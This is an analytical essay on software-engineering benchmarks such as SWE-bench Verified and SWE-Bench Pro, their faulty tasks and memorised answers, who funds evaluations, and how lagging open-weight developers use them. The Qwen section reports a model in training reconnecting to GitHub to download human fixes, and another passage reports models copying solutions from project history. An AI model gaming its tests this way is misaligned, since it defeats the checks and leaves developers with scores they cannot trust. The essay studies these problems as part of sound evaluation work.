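OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified from SWE-bench, an academic benchmark that began in a Princeton basement and attracted little interest at first, according to *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks* (2025), Latent Space's interview with its co-creator John Yang. The original paper, *SWE-bench* (2023), describes 2,294 software faults from 12 Python projects. Anthropic's Claude 2, the best model in the first round of tests, fixed 1.96% of them, or about 45. The researchers also trained their own model for the task, and it too could fix only the simplest faults.

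By August 2024, the best agents solved 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench. OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark in an early version of its safety policy, to help judge whether a model had reached Medium risk for acting autonomously, but it suspected that some tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked a random sample, with three people looking at each task. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the sample and left about 539 tasks, from which OpenAI chose 500.

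With the best publicly available harness, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Part of the increase came from easier tasks, since about 22% of the original tasks would take an engineer over an hour, compared with fewer than 10% of the new ones. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the faulty tasks in the original had been making models look weaker than they were.

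Publicity can't fully explain why OpenAI corrected the benchmark. A higher score made OpenAI's model look better, but also more dangerous under the company's own policy, and the corrections helped rival models equally. OpenAI could have kept the corrected benchmark private if it had wanted only information, but it released the tasks and all the reviewers' notes, which gave the industry a shared test and made OpenAI's own scores easier to believe.

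OpenAI also learned from harnesses that outsiders had built. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with one called CodeR. OpenAI used this gap to explain why its safety policy calls for repeated testing, even after training has ended. The public leaderboard showed OpenAI how much other people could get out of its model, without OpenAI having to build many harnesses itself.

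Other developers soon adopted the new version. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates benchmarks on their quality and influence, gives SWE-bench a usage count of 57, the highest of its ten top-ranked benchmarks.

### Why OpenAI dropped it

OpenAI warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the SWE-bench tasks, but it kept reporting scores for another 18 months. In the last six of those months, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, whose hosts had been joking about how small the changes were, points out that Anthropic's score fell by 0.1 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which is half a task on a benchmark of 500.

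OpenAI carried out the audit to find out why progress had slowed, and found serious faults in about 82 tasks. It chose which tasks to audit by running its o3 model 64 times, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required a detail missing from the instructions, such as the name of a new function. A model that failed all 82 and solved every other task would score 83.6%, and the best score was already within three points of that.

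Scores near the limit were also hard to interpret because models could reproduce memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option, `edit_only`, that the instructions didn't mention. GPT-5.2's private reasoning included information about the option from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions.

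OpenAI says that SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress when it was new, and that it stopped using the benchmark once the signal had gone, as a company looking for information would. It also announced that its own model had memorised part of the test, which a company that cared only about publicity would be unlikely to do. OpenAI may still have been glad to stop reporting a score that barely moved.

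### A replacement with worse faults

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. Scale AI says in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) that it built the benchmark because frontier models were scoring so highly on SWE-bench Verified. The same four models came top on both benchmarks, but their scores were much lower on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI recommended the new benchmark mainly because no model could recite a complete solution to any of its tasks from memory. OpenAI did not report checking whether the tests were fair.

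The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviewed 100 random tasks with Claude's help and found that many tests barely examined the feature they were supposed to check. In one task, the tests required a wrong answer. They came from a version of the program Flipt in which the operators "is one of" and "is not one of" mistakenly did the same thing. Flipt's programmers later fixed the error, but SWE-Bench Pro kept the old tests, so a model that wrote "is not one of" correctly would fail. The post urged readers not to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. A commenter later described an audit of the whole benchmark that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, and wrote that the benchmark's maintainers had not replied to a report of the problem.

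OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, more than four months after the post. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review of all 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents examined these and a researcher made the final decision. Software engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks separately.

| OpenAI's review | Tasks it covered | Share with serious faults |
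|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2024 | 1,699 chosen at random | 68.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2026 | 138 that o3 often failed | 59.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 2026, by agents and a researcher | 731 | 27.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 2026, by engineers | 731 | 34.1% |

The four percentages are not directly comparable. The first is high partly because a single objection was enough to remove a task, and the second covers only tasks that a strong model found difficult. The known faults affect only about a sixth of all tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The share of faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which replaced it, could be up to twice as high, unless many of the Verified tasks that OpenAI didn't audit are also faulty.

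The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, the top model passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers considered only 482 sound, so it must have passed at least 105 faulty ones. Tests that check too little can explain up to about 69 of these, going by the engineers' most common choice of fault. The model also passed at least 36 tasks whose tests were unfair in some other way. It may have correctly guessed an unstated requirement or had access to the answer.

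There is evidence that some models did have access. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents in mid-June because some models had copied the solution from the project's history. The change benefited OpenAI. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, had scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro in that ranking and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. After Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with a different one, GPT-5.5's overall score rose from 65 to 76, passing Claude Opus 4.8's.

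OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to criticise the benchmark, but its criticism is still credible because an independent writer and a benchmarking company had already found serious problems. It is unclear what OpenAI took from their findings, since its retraction mentions neither. The finding in the forum post could have been new to OpenAI, and it was public for months while the recommendation stood. Either nobody at OpenAI who could act on the warning read it, or they did not trust it.

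The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the non-profit reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, fixing some faults in the testing software along the way. This confirmed OpenAI's figures, but repeating the tests could not have revealed broken tasks, which produce the same wrong result no matter who runs them, so someone had to read the tasks to find them.

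OpenAI also acknowledged how much influence such scores have inside the company. It tracks each new model on external and internal benchmarks, and warned that flawed ones can end up "misrepresenting safety cases and affecting research priorities". A good outside benchmark can presumably improve OpenAI's research, since a bad one can misdirect it. This suggests that publishing a benchmark can make a difference to a frontier developer, although SWE-bench is unusually popular and most new benchmarks will never have comparable influence.

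### Anthropic's request for more tests

Developers have also asked outsiders to create new tests. On 1 July 2024, Anthropic offered to fund evaluations from other organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024) quotes the company's explanation that "the demand is outpacing the supply". Anthropic had hired a full-time coordinator, promised applicants access to its own specialists, and said it might invest in the best projects or buy them.

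Anthropic wanted tests of dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and weapons, and of advanced skills in science and other subjects. According to Tarantola's *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*, the company was willing to pay for "tens of thousands" of new questions and longer tasks, hard enough to challenge graduate students.

SiliconANGLE was suspicious of Anthropic's offer because AI companies can profit from benchmarks that make their models look good. It also worried that researchers would have to accept the company's definitions of safety. These concerns are reasonable, but very difficult questions make poor publicity, at least until a model can answer them.

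The large number of questions could suggest that they are for training, because extra questions soon add little precision to a single test score. A score of 50% has a margin of error of 4.4 points with 500 questions and one point with 10,000, and few decisions depend on that difference. But a company that wanted to measure many abilities separately would also need a large number, since 20,000 questions spread over 40 subjects would give only 500 per subject. The number alone therefore doesn't show whether the questions are for training or testing.

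It is unclear how many of these questions Anthropic received. The programme didn't end the shortage, and almost two years later, in April 2026, Anthropic was still calling the supply of benchmarks a bottleneck. OpenAI also needed new benchmarks. When it dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it asked companies and universities to help build them from tasks that had never been public.

These statements are fairly strong evidence that frontier developers can't make all the tests they want, because a company gains little publicity from admitting it has trouble measuring its own models. The 2026 admission also came in a technical discussion of uncertainty, where it weakened Anthropic's own estimates.

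A later Anthropic programme offers $5 million for independent tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing, for example when someone in distress confides in a model over a long conversation. Anthropic wants clinicians and psychologists to design the tests, and it wants proof that automatic graders agree with human experts. The tests measure behaviour rather than capability, but the programme suggests that developers look for outside help when a test needs experts they have few of on staff.

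### Who pays, and for what

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to compensate all the outside organisations that assess its models, with money or free use of the models, though some decline. The compensation never depends on the result, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the amount. OpenAI reviews and approves what the assessors publish, and its contracts treat the output of unreleased models as confidential.

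The right of approval makes an assessor's public support less convincing but doesn't reduce what the company can learn. A company that wanted only credibility would therefore have some reason to give up the right. OpenAI's right of approval is weak evidence about its motives, though, because the company also has trade secrets to protect.

Developers keep going back to the same testers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 among its recent work. METR does some evaluations in partnership with the developers, partly to try out how outside testing should work. Both sides could find these partnerships worthwhile even when a particular result is unsurprising.

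Charities have paid for several benchmarks that measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which developers worry about. A Stanford team received $2.9 million in July 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. Open Philanthropy's *New York University LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* records another $2.1 million, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* records $3.4 million over three years from June 2025.

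The three grants total $8.4 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford. A thousand people using AI at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher in August 2026 would incur that much in AI costs in two weeks. Developers may have chosen not to pay for these benchmarks even if they had a use for them, because each company can wait for someone else to fund a test that will be free to everyone. A company that runs a free benchmark also reveals less about the benchmark's value than one that pays for a private test.

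Even when a developer buys tasks, the purpose can be unclear, because the same task can serve as a test or as a training environment. In a training environment, the model attempts a task, a program grades the result, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. A SWE-bench task already has everything this requires: the broken code, the user's report and the hidden tests. Sellers and developers usually keep their contracts private, and no reliable public total separates spending on tests from spending on training.

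The terms of a deal can sometimes indicate why a developer wanted it. An outside group that only measures a model can keep the answers and do the grading itself, as Epoch AI does with part of FrontierMath. OpenAI has the answers to the rest, but this doesn't prove a purpose beyond measurement either, because a buyer might want the answers so it can run the test whenever it likes.

### Advice on an open-weight model

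The clearest case of outsiders changing what a frontier developer did is OpenAI's own testing of its gpt-oss models, in which outsiders ran no tests. The models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and retrain them. OpenAI can't take such a model back after release, so it wanted to know beforehand how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Its staff used adversarial fine-tuning, training the model to be as good as possible at dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, to see whether it would reach the High level in OpenAI's safety policy.

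Few outside groups have the equipment and skills to repeat such an experiment. OpenAI therefore showed assessors its training method and records of its test runs, and asked them for recommendations over several weeks. It changed the final fine-tuning process in response to their comments, and published which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the others.

The reviewers very probably told OpenAI something useful about its method. OpenAI did extra work to change the process, and it published the suggestions it rejected, which gave critics something to argue about. If it had wanted only credibility, it could have thanked the reviewers and left the experiment as it was. It is less certain that the reviewers changed OpenAI's estimate of the danger, because OpenAI describes the changes without comparing the results before and after.

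This kind of advice could also help a developer's research more than a score would. If a reviewer suggests a better way to train a model for dangerous biology, the same method may also work better for harmless biology. The risk is probably small in this case because the assessors were commenting on methods OpenAI had already developed, but people debating whether to publish benchmarks usually overlook it.

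For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI also asked outside biology experts to invent scenarios, work through them with a model that doesn't refuse requests, and rate how much the model would help a novice. The Frontier Model Forum admits that developers may lack the data or expertise to test highly specialised or classified subjects by themselves. In classified fields, even a very rich company can't solve this by hiring experts unless a government helps.

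### What people who use benchmarks say

Interviews can reveal uses of benchmarks that never appear in company announcements. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided not to. The interviewees included academics, policy staff, engineers and a venture capitalist.

Almost all interviewees found benchmarks useful for judging whether one model was better than another. Low scores had more influence than high ones. A research engineer said a terrible result could be a "hammer blow" that ended a project. A scientist who worked on products said that when scores fell, his team looked for mistakes and worked late to find a different checkpoint to release. But a software developer had never seen anyone launch or cancel anything because of a benchmark.

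The influence of low scores fits how OpenAI reacted when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3. A disappointing result gives engineers more to investigate than a good one, which mostly confirms what they had hoped. If frontier developers behave like the people interviewed, an outside test is most likely to affect them when their model does badly on it.

People in product and policy jobs mostly found public benchmarks too unlike real use to support important decisions. Some built their own tests, and others relied on people trying the model. The scientist who described the late nights built his tests around his company's own safety rules, so the scores that alarmed his team may well have been internal. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but much less useful for judging which of two people is healthier. By that analogy,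 a public benchmark is more useful to a developer comparing two versions of its own model than to a customer comparing two companies.

Academics were much more satisfied, and one said that a paper that didn't beat the benchmark wouldn't get published. Hardy and colleagues also recall that DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded a standard test for speech recognition in the 1980s. This outside test sped up development because researchers could run it often enough to see whether each small change helped, but the field had previously lacked a good way to measure its progress.

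The interviews took place in September 2024, a month after SWE-bench Verified was released. The participants are anonymous, and their job titles don't reveal whether any of them worked for a frontier developer. The researchers found many of them through their own contacts and other participants' recommendations, so the results are not a representative survey of the industry. The interviews are better evidence of how benchmarks can affect decisions than of how often this happens at the largest companies.

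## What smaller and lagging developers learn

The variance model leaves out some of the ways a published evaluation can help a developer. In it, an outside test removed 40% of a lagging developer's uncertainty but only 15% of a frontier developer's. Besides showing where a model fails, a published evaluation can set a target, supply tasks that a developer can turn into training material, and prove that a level of ability is reachable.

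Companies that release open-weight models are the easiest to study because they often publish long reports on how they trained the models. Four of the leading companies are Chinese: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen).

### Targets

Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives an open-weight coding model's scores on 23 public benchmarks and competitions. Fourteen test coding, five test general knowledge and reasoning, and four are mathematics competitions. Moonshot's *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a coding model trained to find and repair faults and evaluated on SWE-bench Verified.

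Z.ai uses such benchmarks to measure its distance from the leaders. *GLM-5* (2026) reports scores on SWE-bench Verified of 77.8% for Z.ai's new model, 73.8% for its previous one and 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. By this measure, Z.ai had narrowed its gap with Opus 4.5 from 7.1 points to 3.1 points, or about 16 tasks. Z.ai published these scores in February 2026, the month OpenAI dropped the benchmark because of its faulty tasks and memorised answers. Lagging developers can still use a benchmark that the leaders have exhausted, but its faults affect their scores too.

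These companies also have private tests. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) includes an internal comparison with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 527 Chinese report-writing tasks. Z.ai built its own suite of longer programming jobs. Each coding program expects a model to write its commands in a particular format, and Alibaba's Qwen team found that ordinary repair tasks missed a common problem with these formats. On the team's own test of five such programs, GPT-5.2 averaged 49.3% and Qwen3-Coder-Next 92.7%. In the variance model, a company with tests like these may be closer to the frontier developer than to the lagging one, at least in the fields it cares about most.

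### How Qwen used the scores

Qwen's training experiments are evidence that the team learned something from outside tests. A long table of scores is weaker evidence because it could be mere advertising. In one experiment, the team used an older Qwen model to rewrite web pages as clean text before training on them. Scores on two outside coding benchmarks rose from 54.4 to 63.1 and from 36.0 to 48.4, while the score on a third rose by less than two points. In another, the team kept the amount of training data fixed but used more command formats, and the score on SWE-bench Verified improved. In both cases, Qwen used benchmarks to help choose a training method, not as training data.

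The Qwen team also had to check how its model earned its scores. Researchers had already warned that repair tasks could leak later versions of a program, and the team had taken the usual precautions. During training, the model learned new ways around them, reconnecting to GitHub, the website where programmers publish their code, and downloading the human fix. The team then blocked any command that combined a link to the code with certain networking terms, and its manual checks suggested that the cheating had practically stopped. A lagging developer can therefore benefit from both a benchmark and published criticism of it.

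### From SWE-bench to a released model

The link between SWE-bench and Qwen3-Coder-Next is unusually well documented. SWE-bench has few tasks, and training on them would spoil the test, so researchers copied its format. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) presents 2,438 similar tasks from 11 Python projects that SWE-bench does not use.

SWE-bench built its tasks from past repairs, which took a lot of manual work. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead started with working programs and broke them, for example by asking a language model to rewrite a function, deleting a condition or undoing an old repair. It kept a change only if it made at least one test fail. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects, cost $1,360 and took one person about 20 hours.

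Yang and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt thousands of these tasks and trained a Qwen model on 5,016 successful attempts. The Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 7% to 40.2%, a record for open-weight models at the time. One team member worked for Alibaba's Qwen group.

Alibaba built on SWE-smith and three similar projects to create about 800,000 tasks in several programming languages. It also made tasks from real fixes on GitHub and used existing open datasets, including SWE-Gym. Its Qwen3-Coder-Next model scored about 71% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with about 78% for Claude Opus 4.5 with the same harnesses. The model takes little compute to run because it uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters at a time.

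Academic work clearly influenced this model, but the size of the effect is unknown because Alibaba doesn't report training a version without the borrowed tasks. Alibaba could probably have managed without the academic datasets, which may mainly have saved it time. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes a method for turning real software projects into training environments on a much larger scale, which Alibaba applied to its flagship model.

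Smaller groups had fewer alternatives. Yang and colleagues began their project because a shortage of good training data was holding back open coding models. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) calls data and training environments "first-class bottlenecks" in research on coding agents. A lack of the tasks and automatic graders that come with benchmarks can therefore limit progress, even if the claim that progress is "not bottlenecked on benchmarks" is right about the tests themselves.

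The number of tasks matters less than their quality. In a controlled comparison, *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) found that SWE-smith's 50,000 mostly artificial tasks were slightly less effective for training than SWE-Gym's 2,438 real ones. A small developer that copies a benchmark's format still has to find realistic problems.

### An experiment with 1,700 tasks

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, measured how much training on such tasks can improve a strong open-weight model. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data and supplied the tasks, so the company benefits from a good result. They trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-written tasks, 1,000 in the style of SWE-bench and 700 in the style of Terminal-Bench. None of the tasks overlapped with the benchmarks in the final evaluation.

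The model's reward for each attempt was the share of the requested checks that it passed. On the tasks that resembled SWE-bench, the reward fell to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. Partial credit is especially useful on hard tasks because the training method compares attempts within a group of eight. If the grader records only success or failure, a model that solves a task on 5% of attempts will fail all eight about 66% of the time and learn nothing from those groups. With partial credit, training can favour the attempts that came closest.

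| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

All the benchmarks except SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1 came out after Surge AI had collected its tasks, so the company couldn't have written the tasks to match them. The improvement on SWE-Marathon is only four tasks, but the gain across all the new benchmarks is too large to be chance. However, the study has no control group, and a model that had practised the same number of coding tasks in another format might have improved just as much. The result shows that well-made practice tasks help, but developers might have thought of grading code with automatic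 tests even if nobody had published SWE-bench.

Mehta and colleagues also show how a benchmark can reveal where a model fails. The original model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE still passed 86% of the checks for the requested feature, but the score counts these near misses as complete failures. The researchers read the records and found that the model often forgot a requirement, tested only the cases it had already handled, or broke an existing feature. A small developer with staff to read the records can learn this from a public benchmark without paying anyone to write tasks.

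### Proof that something is possible

When a leading model gets a high score, lagging developers learn that existing methods can produce the tested ability. They rarely need an outside evaluator to learn this, because they can usually buy access to the leading model and test it themselves. Qwen's team, for instance, ran its main coding tests on every rival model in the comparison.

Abilities that the leading companies block are harder to measure. In summer 2026, AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 alongside leading American models whose safeguards the institutes had switched off. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the American models achieved the most serious kind of attack on 20 of the 41 software flaws in ExploitBench, and Kimi K3 on none. Moonshot could not have measured this difference through an ordinary account. But the result did not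 show how to close the gap, and by September OpenAI was itself advertising a score of 100% on ExploitBench.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Some evaluators say they want to help smaller companies. In 2025, Scale AI agreed to develop tests with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and offered them to "model builders of all sizes". It said builders could use what they learned to improve their models before release. Scale AI had a commercial reason to promote its tests, and its statement isn't evidence that any small developer improved a model this way. But the statement does show that at least one evaluator considered better model performance a benefit of testing.

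Access to an evaluation can still be very unequal in practice. On Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Each model's rating depends on how often it wins and how strong its opponents are. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests and 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site.

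"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 study of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, found that a few companies had tested many unreleased models privately and published only the result for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of the year. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

Companies also received the questions that users asked their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. To test whether the data helped, they trained a model on different amounts of it. When they increased its share of the training mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model's other abilities improved little.

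LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many models as capacity allowed. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so a gain there doesn't prove a gain on Chatbot Arena.

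LMArena accused Singh and colleagues of undercounting open models, which it said made up 40.9% of the site. The figure it disputed covered only models that the researchers classed as fully open-source. Adding their figure for open-weight models gives 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total.

Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree more about how much a company gains by publishing its best result. Singh and colleagues gave two inconsistent summaries of their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten models and about 50 points from 20. LMArena pointed out that the size of the gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in. If each rating has a margin of error of 20 points, the best of 27 identical models will on average look about 20 points too good. This supports LMArena's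 view that luck alone would not produce a gain of 100 points.

Singh and colleagues have the stronger argument about access to information. A company that tests 27 models gets 27 results, while everyone else sees at most one. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies had avoided this point. LMArena later said it would state more clearly that every developer may test several models, and would mark some new ratings as provisional. But a company with more models to test still has an advantage, even if every developer has the same permission. Lagging developers aren't always small, either. Meta had the resources to test 27 variants, even though its Llama models usually trailed the best closed ones.

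### How far behind open models are

If published evaluations help lagging developers a lot, we might expect them to stay close to the leaders. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated for Epoch AI in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts the gap in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

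Other tests give different figures. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's overall index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a result for a test on interpreting photographs of furniture assembly. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) had models play timed games of Risk, and Kimi did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro or slightly worse.

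| Test | Approximate lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index (GLM-5.2) | 3.4 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks (GLM-5.2) | 4 months |
| AISI's practice network, The Last Ones (GLM-5.2) | Just under 7 months |
| Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Timed games of Risk (Kimi) | 10–13 months |

The lag is longest on the more unusual tests, as one would expect if lagging developers concentrate on abilities that popular benchmarks measure. But the unusual tests also require particular skills, such as understanding photographs or deciding quickly, and open models could be weak at those for other reasons.

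AISI tracks how far open-weight models trail the frontier in cybersecurity because that lag gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can get similar models without safeguards. If outside tests helped open-weight developers catch up, they could shorten that time without speeding up the frontier. Attackers may not even need a model that matches the leaders. In CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, Albert Ziegler of XBOW said that cheaper models had become good enough to be worth running many times on the same problem.

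### Why the lag doesn't reveal its cause

Even a shrinking lag would be poor evidence that evaluations were the cause, because lagging developers have many other ways to catch up. They can read about new training methods, hire people who have worked for the leaders, or train on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, as Yang and colleagues did with Claude. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable and of having access to Nvidia chips that the United States restricts. If true, these allegations could explain much of Moonshot's progress without any contribution from benchmarks.

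Computing power alone probably can't explain how close open developers are to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computing power to train Kimi K2.5 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with GPT-5's 150. Moonshot must have gained from better methods, better data or training on a stronger model's answers, and any of these could have involved outside benchmarks.

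A constant lag is even harder to interpret. If open and closed developers both improve by 14 points a year, the lag stays the same whether outside evaluations account for most of the open developers' progress or none of it. A benchmark that speeds up both groups equally also leaves the difference in their scores unchanged.

Kimi K3's uneven results are a partial test of whether public benchmarks are enough to help a lagging developer catch up. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that K3 was second only to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work. On ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, it scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 on Claude's answers, which would include little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks it. The results could also be uneven because Moonshot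 chose to put little effort into hacking. Public hacking benchmarks already existed, so they were evidently not enough to close the gap.

An experiment could separate the value of the tasks from the value of a stronger model's answers. Researchers would train three copies of one model with equal computing budgets. The first would practise tasks in a benchmark's format and learn only from automatic grades, the second would learn from a stronger model's solutions to the same tasks, and the third would practise unrelated coding tasks. The second copy's lead over the first would measure how much the stronger model's solutions help, and the first copy's lead over the third would measure how much the benchmark's format helps.

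Measuring the effect of publication would require a different design. An evaluation institute could build two similar test suites in each of several fields, publish one of each pair at random and keep the other private. If lagging developers then caught up faster on the published suites, publication would be the likely cause. The institute would also need to test developers on new tasks similar to the published ones, because a developer that had only memorised the published tasks would do no better on the new tasks than on the private suite.
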